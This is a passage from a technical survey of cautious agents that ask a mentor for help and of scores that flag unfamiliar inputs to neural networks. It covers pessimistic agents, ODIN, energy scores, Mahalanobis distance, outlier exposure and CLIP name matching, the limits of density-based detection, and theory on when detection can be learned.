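*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies worst-case planning to the agent's entire model of the world, whereas the robot in the lava experiment was uncertain only about the value of terrain. The agent starts with a large set of possible world-models and updates their probabilities as it gains experience. At each step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, for example 95%, and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. A mentor, who may be a person or a known safe program, takes over when the mentor's policy might do much better, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

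Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even one its designers did not think of.

The proof depends on a model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No experience can count against this model more than against the truth, because the two make identical predictions until the event. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set, so any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or hands over to the mentor. The probability that this protection holds throughout the agent's life is at least

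1 − (1 − β)/p,

where p is the model's initial probability. If p is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999.

The result requires the true world and the mentor's policy to be among the models that the agent considers, and checking whether the event has happened must not take too much computation. It does not protect against harms that have already happened once, and the mentor can still cause the event. The agent is also generally impossible to compute in practice, and its performance results apply only in the limit of infinite time. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a related agent that treats any unprecedented event as a possible cause of very low reward from then on. Of the first T steps, this agent spends at most about T^(2/3) log T on exploration led by the mentor, plus a constant number on requests made for safety.

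### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar inputs

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use distances between inputs instead of reasoning over all possible worlds. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe (irreparable harm). The agent tries to keep the product of these probabilities close to a mentor's. It never observes the probabilities and learns only by asking the mentor what to do.

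Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, meaning that if the mentor's action is safe for one input, it is nearly as safe for a similar one. This assumption alone does not keep the agent safe. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and the right one of two actions in each section is independent of the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Local generalisation can limit the risk from a wrong guess to at most one in 20,000, but these risks add up, and the agent's chance of getting through all million rounds is below one in 50,000, whereas the mentor would have had no accidents. They prove more generally that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

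The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. The algorithm learns which policy fits the mentor's past answers and proposes an action for each input. If the mentor has already recommended that action for a similar enough input, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it asks the mentor for help. Learning keeps wrong proposals rare, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. As the time horizon grows, both the extra risk compared with the mentor and the rate of asking approach zero.

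Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this from avoiding catastrophe to earning a high reward. Some of the agent's actions have permanent effects, and there is no reset after a mistake. Earlier guarantees often compared the agent with a policy placed in the agent's current situation, so an agent that had done irreversible damage could still count as optimal. Plaut and colleagues instead compared it with a mentor who starts from the same place but acts separately. Over time, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and it asks the mentor for help less often.

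"Less often" can still mean very often. The bound on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Without constants and other factors, this gives the following shares of steps:

| Measurements | After a million steps | After a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

These are upper bounds, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with existing data could improve them greatly. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use because it needs exact distances between situations, which they compare to having a perfect OOD detector. For camera images, even a one-pixel shift can make ordinary distances misleading.

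*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor to ask. The agent can either follow a baseline policy, which could bring unlimited losses, or do nothing, which earns a reward of zero. If the inputs are independent samples from one source, the agent can learn when to act, and its average shortfall goes to zero. If every input is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can achieve this, because there is no safe way to find out when acting is better than doing nothing. The approach also requires doing nothing to be safe, which is often not true for a car on a motorway. From 2023, engineers also built robots that ask people for help, using statistical thresholds instead of these algorithms.

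### SAIL-ON

In 2019, the US military research agency DARPA invited proposals for its programme Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty, or SAIL-ON. The programme defined novelty as situations that violate explicit or implicit assumptions in an agent's model of the external world, according to *NovPhy* (2023), a paper on a test environment for physical reasoning. This definition is broader than semantic shift because it also covers familiar objects that behave differently. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists the programme's eight levels of novelty: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. Some teams built generators that introduced novelties into simulated worlds, and others built agents to cope with them.

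Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) explain in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* that the evaluations measured whether agents could detect a novelty, characterise it and adapt to it. They were mapping possible military novelties to the same theory so that they could test the programme's agents in military settings.

One of the test worlds was the board game Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports how one team's agent performed in trials run by an independent evaluator. Each trial had 100 games against three standard opponents. The evaluator introduced a novelty in one game and kept it for the remaining games. The trials covered three types of novelty, each at three levels of difficulty.

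Without novelty, the agent won 76% of its games. In the nine novelty conditions, its detection accuracy ranged from 32% to 90%, and was 52% or lower in six. It won more often than the best competing agent in eight conditions. In the ninth, it won 29% of games, compared with 43% for the competitor. Four equally good players would each win 25%, so this novelty removed most of the agent's advantage.

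The agent's detection accuracy was a poor guide to its win rate. For one type of novelty, it had a detection accuracy of at most 52% but still won 75% to 82% of its games, about as many as without novelty. In one condition of another type, its detection accuracy was 75%, but its win rate fell to 62%.

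## Scores that flag unfamiliar inputs to neural networks, from 2015

A cautious agent can hold back or ask for help only if it recognises that a situation is unfamiliar. A robot with a camera usually has to rely on the neural network that classifies its images for this signal. The network's own confidence is one possible signal, but in 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed that image networks can be highly confident about pictures that people find unrecognisable. Researchers have since proposed many other scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

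### Why networks are confident far from their training data

The last layer of an image classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f_1, …, f_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / [exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)]

Hendrycks and Gimpel blame much of the overconfidence on the exponential, which turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. With only two classes, equal logits give each a probability of 50%, and raising one logit by 3 takes that class to 95%. As under Chow's rule, an image that resembles no class can still get high confidence. It gets low confidence only if its logits happen to be almost equal, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure this.

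Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the design of ReLU networks, a very common type, makes them overconfident on inputs far from their training data. Each unit in a ReLU network passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Multiplying almost any input to the network by a large enough number brings the network's confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 100%.

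The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network is made of linear pieces. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, every logit is a linear function of the input. There are finitely many patterns of switched-on units, so they divide the input space into finitely many regions, and each region is convex, meaning that a straight line cannot leave it and come back. A line that runs outwards from the origin through x therefore changes region only a limited number of times and then stays in one region forever. In that last region, each logit has the form

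f_k(αx) = α s_k + a_k,

where the slope s_k and the constant a_k do not depend on α. The class with the largest slope pulls ahead of the others by a gap that grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns a growing gap into a probability that approaches 1. Suppose the two logits are 0.3α + 1 and 0.1α + 2. At α = 1 the second class leads with 69%. At α = 10 the first leads with 73%, and at α = 50 it has 99.99%. The theorem needs only a mild condition, that no two classes have identical linear functions in a region.

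Hein and colleagues also proved that a classifier does not behave this way if its logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples, as in the density estimates of the 1990s. Far from the data, all the logits shrink towards zero, so the classifier assigns the classes nearly equal probabilities.

The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and cannot be scaled without limit, but in practice the range offers little protection. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, the median scaling factor was 8.1. After they moved the pixels back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the images. It was also 80% confident on average about photographs of house numbers,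 compared with 95% for new photographs of its own ten classes.

### Scores from the logits

That gap between 80% and 95% is the basis of the simplest detector, which uses the largest softmax probability as its score and flags inputs below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel found in 2016 that this score separates familiar from unfamiliar images fairly well even when the probabilities are far too high. Their digit classifier was overconfident about random noise but usually even more confident about digits, so the AUROC was 90%. It was 95% when a CIFAR-10 network had to tell its own classes from photographs of scenes. The score did worse when the unfamiliar inputs were closer to the training data. The AUROC was only 61% when a program trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text was used to distinguish that text from blog posts.

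ODIN, the detector introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, makes two changes to this score. It divides every logit by a temperature T before the softmax, and it shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score:

S(x; T) = max_k exp(f_k(x)/T) / [exp(f_1(x)/T) + … + exp(f_K(x)/T)]

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of log S(x; T))

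The detector then computes S for x′. At a temperature of 1,000, the exponentials are almost linear, and the score is approximately (1/K)[1 + (f_max − f_mean)/T]. It therefore measures how far the largest logit exceeds the mean of all the logits, whereas the ordinary softmax score depends little on logits well below the largest. The pixel shift helps because it tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones.

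In one test, ODIN reduced a CIFAR-10 network's FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images it accepts when set to accept 95% of familiar ones, from 34.7% to 4.3%. But the researchers chose the temperature T and perturbation size ε separately for each unfamiliar test set, using 1,000 of its images. The ODIN paper reports that the choice of tuning images made little difference. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) avoids this tuning by choosing ε without unfamiliar data.

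Temperature can't recover everything that softmax removes. Suppose a network with two classes, kettle and mug, processes two images:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits (kettle, mug) | 10, 8 | 2, 0 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Softmax confidence at T = 1,000 | 0.5005 | 0.5005 |
| Energy | −10.1 | −2.1 |

Both images have a gap of 2 between their logits, and softmax depends only on the gap. The confidence is 1/(1 + e^−2), or 0.88, for both, and no temperature can separate them. The last row uses the energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed as a replacement:

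E(x) = −T log[exp(f_1(x)/T) + … + exp(f_K(x)/T)]

With T = 1, image A has an energy of −log(e^10 + e^8), or −10.1, and image B has an energy of −2.1. Low energy indicates a familiar input, so a detector with a threshold of −5 accepts A and flags B. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph has a confidence of 1.0 and an energy of −11.2, while an image of a house number has a confidence of 0.99 and an energy of −7.1.

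"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" argues that training lowers the energy of familiar images because it raises the logit of the correct class. But training also lowers the other logits, and adding the same number to every logit changes the energy without changing the usual training loss. Two training images of kettles whose logits differed only by such a constant would have the same loss but different energies. Training therefore often produces low energy on familiar images, but the loss does not require it. The theorem on ReLU networks also applies to the energy score. If the largest slope among the logits is positive, scaling up an input lowers its energy without limit, so the input looks more and more familiar.

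Tests of the energy score have given mixed results. On a CIFAR-10 network, Liu and colleagues used it in place of plain softmax confidence and reduced the average FPR95 over six sets of unfamiliar images from 51% to 33%. Six years later Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, compared the two scores on a different CIFAR-10 network using OpenOOD v1.5, a shared set of tests that divides unfamiliar images into near ones, which resemble the training classes, and far ones, such as digits and textures. The energy score did worse, with an FPR95 of 61% on near images and 42% on far ones, compared with 48% and 32% for softmax confidence.

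### Distances between features

The logits summarise the features, which are the few hundred or few thousand numbers in the network's second-to-last layer. A detector can instead measure how far an image's features h(x) are from those of the training images. This avoids comparing raw pixels, which made earlier distance methods fail. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents such distances as a way to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

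In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) computed the average feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around their class average. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

D(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where familiar images vary a lot. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. An image that differs from the class average by 10 in the first feature has a D of 1, which is ordinary. An image that differs by 5 in the second has a D of 25 and is probably unfamiliar, even though its Euclidean distance from the average is smaller.

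The score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that if the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, Bayes' rule gives exactly the softmax formula used in the network's last layer. This makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it, because features with other distributions can produce the same formula.

In their most striking result, a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 detected 90.9% of unfamiliar scene photographs, up from 45.6% with ODIN. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for only part of this improvement. When a CIFAR-10 network was tested on house numbers, softmax confidence detected 32% of them, the Mahalanobis distance alone 55% and ODIN 87%. Adding an ODIN-style pixel shift to the Mahalanobis distance raised its detection rate to 92%, and also combining distances from several layers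 raised it to 96%.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops the Gaussian assumption. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and uses the distance from the new image to its k-th nearest training image as the score. To set the threshold, an engineer computes the same distance for familiar images and sorts them from smallest to largest, as *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes. With 1,000 distances and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th. The method stores features for all the training images it searches, while Lee and colleagues' method needs only the averages and one matrix. Scaling also discards the vectors' original lengths, which affect the logits and hence the energy, so the distance score can flag an image that the energy score does not, or the reverse.

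### Disagreement among several networks

Another approach trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and checks whether they agree. If network m of M gives the probabilities p_m, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out probabilities are, the disagreement is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of network:

I = H(average of the p_m) − average of the H(p_m)

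The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual networks. Subtracting the second removes ambiguity that appears in every network's output. Suppose two networks both give a blurred shape a 50% chance of being a cup and a 50% chance of being a bowl. Both terms are 1 bit, so I is zero. If one network gives a nebuliser a 99% chance of being a kettle and the other gives it a 99% chance of being a lamp, the average is again 50% each, but each network's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, so I is 0.92 bits. A detector based on averaged confidence would treat the blurred shape and the nebuliser alike.

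But if both networks classify the nebuliser as a kettle, I is close to zero and the detector misses it. This can easily happen, because the networks share their training data and may learn the same shortcuts. The theorem on ReLU networks also applies to each of them, so they all tend towards high confidence on inputs far from the training data, and the score works there only if they confidently predict different classes. An ensemble of five also takes about five times the computation of a single network, which matters on a robot with a small processor.

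### Training on sample outliers

Developers can also train a network on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class the same probability on random noise and on the similar images they could find that made the network most confident. For their CIFAR-10 network, average confidence fell from 83% to the minimum of 10% on noise, and from 80% to 26% on images of house numbers. It stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10 but show different kinds of objects.

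Outlier exposure uses real images instead of noise. Training minimises

ordinary loss on familiar images + λ · KL(U ‖ softmax probabilities on outliers),

where U gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K, KL measures how far the network's probabilities are from U, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Liu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with outliers from a collection of 80 million web images. The average FPR95 was 8.5%, compared with 51% for softmax confidence without outliers. Their own variant, which pushes the energy of familiar images below one margin and the energy of outliers above another, reached 3.3%.

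*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) explains that this variant in effect learns to tell two collections of images apart, the familiar training data and the outliers. If p is the probability that an image came from the training data rather than the outliers, the best possible energy for that image is p times the familiar margin plus (1 − p) times the outlier margin. With margins of −20 and −5, an image equally likely to come from either collection has a best possible energy of −12.5. An image of a nebuliser that resembles nothing in either collection can receive any energy between the margins, since neither collection constrains it. Outlier training uses a sample of unfamiliar inputs, so it doesn't have to guess their distribution as earlier density methods did.

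The benefit should therefore depend on how closely the sample resembles what the system later encounters. The figures that Wan and colleagues published in 2026 fit this. They show the FPR95 for softmax confidence with and without outlier exposure:

| Familiar classes | Unfamiliar images | Without outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 48.2% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 31.7% | 13.1% |
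| CIFAR-100 | near | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 58.7% | 54.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 54.8% | 52.6% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 35.4% | 35.2% |

For the two CIFAR networks, the outliers and part of the near test came from different classes of Tiny ImageNet, a set of downsized ImageNet photographs. That may explain why the CIFAR-100 network improved by 24 points on near images but only 4 on far ones. With 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data and the other 800 as outliers, the method produced almost no improvement.

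Wan and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to the uniform target, which trains a network to treat a school bus as no more like a truck than like a cat. Their method replaces that target with a softened version of the network's own prediction, and on ImageNet-200 the FPR95 fell to 50.8% for near images and 33.1% for far ones. In the same comparison, T2FNorm, a training method that uses no outliers, did worse on near images (55.7%) but much better on far ones (25.3%).

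### Comparing images with names

All these detectors start from a classifier with fixed classes. Vision-language models such as CLIP instead learn from captioned images, mostly from the web, to convert pictures and text into vectors that are close together when a caption fits a picture. An engineer can then define the familiar classes by typing their names. Maximum Concept Matching, a widely used detector of this kind, compares the image vector I(x) with the vector T_k of a phrase such as "a photo of a kettle" for each known class:

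S(x) = max_k exp(cos(I(x), T_k)/τ) / [exp(cos(I(x), T_1)/τ) + … + exp(cos(I(x), T_K)/τ)]

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, and τ is a temperature. The detector flags the image if S is below a threshold.

This is a softmax again, and it has the same weakness. Suppose the kitchen robot knows kettles, mugs and plates, and the similarities of a nebuliser photograph to the three phrases are 0.24, 0.20 and 0.18. All are low, but at a temperature of 0.01 the score for "kettle" is 98%. Some detectors therefore add names of unrelated things and measure how much of the total falls on the known classes:

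S(x) = known / (known + unrelated),

where each term is the sum of exp(cos/τ) over the names in that group. If the unrelated names include "inhaler", with a similarity of 0.29, the known classes receive only 0.7% of the total and the detector flags the nebuliser. The extra list need not contain the right word, only one that fits better than the known classes do. Writing such a list is much easier than collecting outlier images, since an engineer can take thousands of nouns from a dictionary. But a badly chosen name does harm. If "teapot" is on the unrelated list, the robot may start to flag its own kettle.

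Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, improved Maximum Concept Matching without any training by averaging its scores over several layers of the image network instead of using only the last. They tested it with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known names and four collections of unfamiliar images. The average FPR95 fell from 45.6% to 29.0% for one version of CLIP and from 42.3% to 30.7% for another. But with the second version, the detector wrongly accepted 46% of the scene photographs from one collection, up from 37%. Two newer vision-language models did not benefit as reliably as CLIP, so the method seems to depend on how CLIP spreads information across its layers.

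These detectors flag an image as unfamiliar when it matches none of the names on a list they are given, even if similar images appeared in training. A model trained on much of the web has probably processed many photographs of nebulisers, and an engineer can make the nebuliser familiar by adding one word to the list. This makes the detector closer to a look-up in records than to the density estimates of the 1990s. That may be what the kitchen robot's makers want, since they care whether the robot can handle the object.

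When a model has been pretrained on billions of web images, a good test result is little evidence of how well it flags objects that are new to it, such as a device that came on the market after its training data were collected. Testing that would require images of things absent from the pretraining data, and it is hard to establish that anything is absent from a collection that large. The same doubt applies to ordinary classifiers that engineers build by adapting a network pretrained on a very large collection.

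### How the detectors compare now

No score is best everywhere, and some that do best on one network fail completely on another. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, ran many detectors on ImageNet classifiers with different designs. ResNet-50 is an older ReLU network, while the newer ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B use other activation functions. The table gives the average FPR95 over five sets of far images.

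| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 65.5% | 78.1% | 61.3% |
| ODIN | 54.0% | 77.6% | 85.6% |
| Energy | 59.1% | 50.3% | 78.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 64.2% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| SCALE | 24.8% | 49.0% | 97.6% |
| DAVIS with its best partner | 22.8% | 39.4% | 37.2% |

SCALE, which rescales the features before computing the energy, is among the best methods on ResNet-50 but accepts nearly every unfamiliar image on Swin-B. Its AUROC on Swin-B is 28.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually rates unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones. Hassan and colleagues attribute such failures to the newer networks' different units and normalisation, which make the features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

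Most networks compute each feature by averaging a detector's response over the whole image, so a strong response in a small region can give the same value as a weak response everywhere. Hassan and colleagues' own method, DAVIS, adds the standard deviation to the average, or replaces the average with the maximum, and passes the result to an existing score. They report the best score to pair with DAVIS for each network, which was SCALE for ResNet-50 and nearest-neighbour distance for Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B. An engineer without unfamiliar test images could not have chosen the pairing this way. Near images remain hard for all three networks. DAVIS with nearest-neighbour distance accepted 59% of them on Swin-B and 71% on ConvNeXt-B, and on ResNet-50 every method accepted at least 76% on average.

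Matching names does not outperform the best classifier-based scores. On the four collections that Meza De la Jara and colleagues also used, SCALE with ResNet-50 averages 21.9% and their name-based detector averages 29.0%, although the two groups ran their tests separately. The name-based detector has the advantage of needing no labelled training images.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, investigated what makes the ranking change. They compared 22 scores on VGG-13, an older convolutional network that they trained from scratch in three ways, and on a vision transformer that they adapted from a pretrained model. They used four sets of familiar classes and five training runs for each combination of network and training method. They measured with CLIP how far each of six collections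 of unfamiliar images was from the familiar ones, sorted the collections into near, middle and far, and identified the scores that were statistically tied for first place.

On VGG-13, the energy and the largest logit were most often among the best scores for near images. For far images, the best scores were mostly those that use the geometry of the features, such as similarity to class averages or distance to the boundaries between classes. This pattern held for all three training methods, though the individual best scores changed. On the vision transformer, no score was consistently best for near images. For middle and far images, the best were mainly those that describe familiar features by a small number of directions and measure how much of an input's features those directions miss. On both networks, softmax-type scores were best at a different task, finding wrong answers on familiar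 images. A team that chooses a detector by how well it catches such mistakes may therefore pick a poor one for new objects.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier connect these differences to neural collapse, the tendency of a trained network's features to bunch around their class averages. VGG-13 showed much stronger collapse than the transformer. Models that were more alike on eight measures of collapse also tended to have more similar rankings of the scores, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.70. The researchers then used the eight measures to predict shortlists of good scores for a network they had not used before, ResNet-18, without any unfamiliar images. They graded each shortlist by its regret, which is the gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22, using a measure of undetected errors averaged over thresholds.

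| | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score, used every time | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The predicted shortlist cut regret by 55% to 80% compared with the best single score. Much of that reduction comes from using a list, because each list contained about eight scores and only the best one counted, whereas an engineer would still have to choose among them. Compared with random lists, the shortlist cut regret by 36% for near and middle images and 65% for far ones.

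The prediction also worked only between closely related networks. On 47 ImageNet models and on the adapted vision transformers, random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones. For such networks, an engineer still has to test candidate detectors on unfamiliar images, and the choice of images affects which detector looks best.

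## Why detectors miss unfamiliar inputs, from 2018

Scores based on a classifier depend on which classes it was trained to tell apart. A generative model instead learns the distribution of whole images, and many can compute a new image's density under that distribution. Such models revived the 1990s idea of rejecting inputs where the training data have low density. In 2018 researchers found that this method fails on ordinary image collections, and later work identified problems that also affect classifier-based scores.

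### High densities for unfamiliar images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model called Glow on one collection of images and then computed the density the model assigned to images from another. They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

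| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Pictures of clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore gives a typical house number about 2^3300 times the density of a typical photograph of the kind it was trained on. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than house numbers.

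A Gaussian distribution in many dimensions shows how this can happen. Suppose an image consists of 1,000 independent numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If r is the distance from the origin, then

log density = constant − r²/2,

so the densest point is the origin. But r² is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, which puts a typical sample at a distance of √1000, or about 31.6. Nearly all samples lie between 29.5 and 33.7. The density at the origin is e^500 times higher, or about 10^217, but the volume within a distance r grows as r^1000, so the region around the origin is far too small to contain any samples in practice.

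If unfamiliar images have the same mean and half the standard deviation, they lie about 15.8 from the origin, where the density is e^375 times that of a typical training image, although the model would practically never generate one. A model fitted to the narrower source would give images from the wider one a very low density, which matches the asymmetry. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues also partly attributed the gap to the location and variance of the two sets of images.

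One proposed remedy is to flag densities that are too high as well as too low. A typicality test does this by accepting only inputs in the typical set, those whose log density is close to the average. In the example, the log density of samples has a standard deviation of about 22, so the test would flag both the origin, which is 500 above the average, and the narrower source, which is 375 above it. But it would accept an input with one value of 31.6 and 999 zeros, because that input has the same density as a typical sample, even though a value 31.6 standard deviations from the mean never occurs in practice. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that typicality depends on what is measured. The origin's distance from the centre is very unusual, but the average of its 1,000 values is typical.

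### Densities depend on the coordinates

Even a perfect density model does not determine which inputs are unusual, because an input's density depends on how the input is described. Suppose a robot handles cubic boxes with sides of up to one metre, and the density of the side length x is 2x. The robot could instead record the area of a face, x², or the volume, x³, without losing information, because each of the three determines the other two.

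| Description | Density of a 10 cm box | Density of a 90 cm box |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Area of a face | 1 | 1 |
| Volume | 6.7 | 0.74 |

The small box looks nine times as unusual as the large one when boxes are described by side length. The two look equally unusual when described by area, and the large box looks nine times as unusual when they are described by volume. The density changes because a new description stretches some regions and compresses others. If f converts the old description into the new one, the new density is the old density divided by the rate at which f changes, or by the determinant of f's derivatives when there are several measurements.

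Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that under weak assumptions, some reversible change of coordinates makes any distribution uniform, so that neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can separate anything. Other changes can give every point an arbitrary density. They argue that a detector's result should not depend on the choice of coordinates, so engineers who use densities need to state what they assume about anomalies. The threshold rule of the 1990s, for example, assumed that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly, but whether they are depends on the coordinates, since boxes spread evenly by side length are not spread evenly by volume.

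The ratio between the densities of unfamiliar and familiar inputs avoids this problem, since a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. But the makers of a detector don't know the density of unfamiliar inputs. If a detector uses only the density of familiar inputs, a better model of the training data can make it worse, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. Familiar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model centred on 0 fits the familiar inputs exactly and has an AUROC of 0.86. A model centred on −100 fits them very badly but has an AUROC of 0.92, because it rates larger numbers as less familiar.

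Newer generative models still have this problem. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model (the type behind many image generators) trained on ImageNet. It detected photographs of unfamiliar plants and animals fairly well but failed badly on pictures of textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately even though it had never trained on them.

### When detection is learnable

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues asked when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if, as the training data grow, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that its type of classifier can achieve. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration and for any share of unfamiliar inputs.

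Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs can make it impossible to separate them perfectly. Suppose familiar objects have widths spread evenly from 10 to 20 cm and unfamiliar ones from 15 to 25 cm. A robot that measures only width can correctly sort objects outside the overlap, but it needs a rule for those between 15 and 20 cm, which could be either.

| Rule for 15 to 20 cm | Error if 10% of objects are unfamiliar | Error if 90% are unfamiliar |
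|---|---|---|
| Accept | 5% | 45% |
| Reject | 45% | 5% |

The better rule depends on the share of unfamiliar objects, and familiar examples carry no information about that share, however many the robot collects. Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that any learnable problem must meet. If α is the share of unfamiliar inputs, then

lowest overall error = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs.

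In the example, accepting everything gives no errors on familiar objects, and rejecting everything gives none on unfamiliar objects, so the right side is zero. The left side is 5% in both columns, so the condition fails.

The AUROC does not depend on the share, but it has a similar problem when the source of unfamiliar objects is unknown. Suppose unfamiliar widths might instead run from 5 to 15 cm. If the robot ranks the narrower half of the familiar range as more familiar, its AUROC is 0.875 for the wide unfamiliar objects and 0.625 for the narrow ones. The opposite ranking swaps these values, so neither ranking is best for both groups of objects.

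Detection can be unlearnable even if the sources of familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that, in this case, fully connected neural networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but about 10^7398 colour images of CIFAR-10 size are possible. With a single familiar class, the algorithm would also need to choose from nearly every possible way of dividing these images into familiar and unfamiliar.

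Knowing something about the sources can make detection learnable again. If the robot's makers know that unfamiliar objects are always wider than 20 cm, accepting everything up to 20 cm is right whatever share of the inputs is unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues generalise this to a compatibility condition. For each familiar source, some available classifier must be nearly the best possible both on familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar source that might accompany them. When the possible inputs are bounded and there are only finitely many candidates for the familiar source, detection is learnable exactly when this condition holds. The condition is plausible for far images, which differ clearly from the training data in content and style. The theorems also imply that no single algorithm will work everywhere.

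Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, turn several of the negative results into positive ones by relaxing the definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires a single number of training examples that is enough for every case, while non-uniform learnability lets the number depend on the case. For example, a robot that accepts only the kinds of object it has already encountered needs far more examples in a house with 20,000 kinds of object than in one with 20. Some number of examples is enough for each house, but no single number is enough for all of them. This guarantee is weaker because the robot's makers may not know how many examples their case requires.

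### Do the scores measure novelty?

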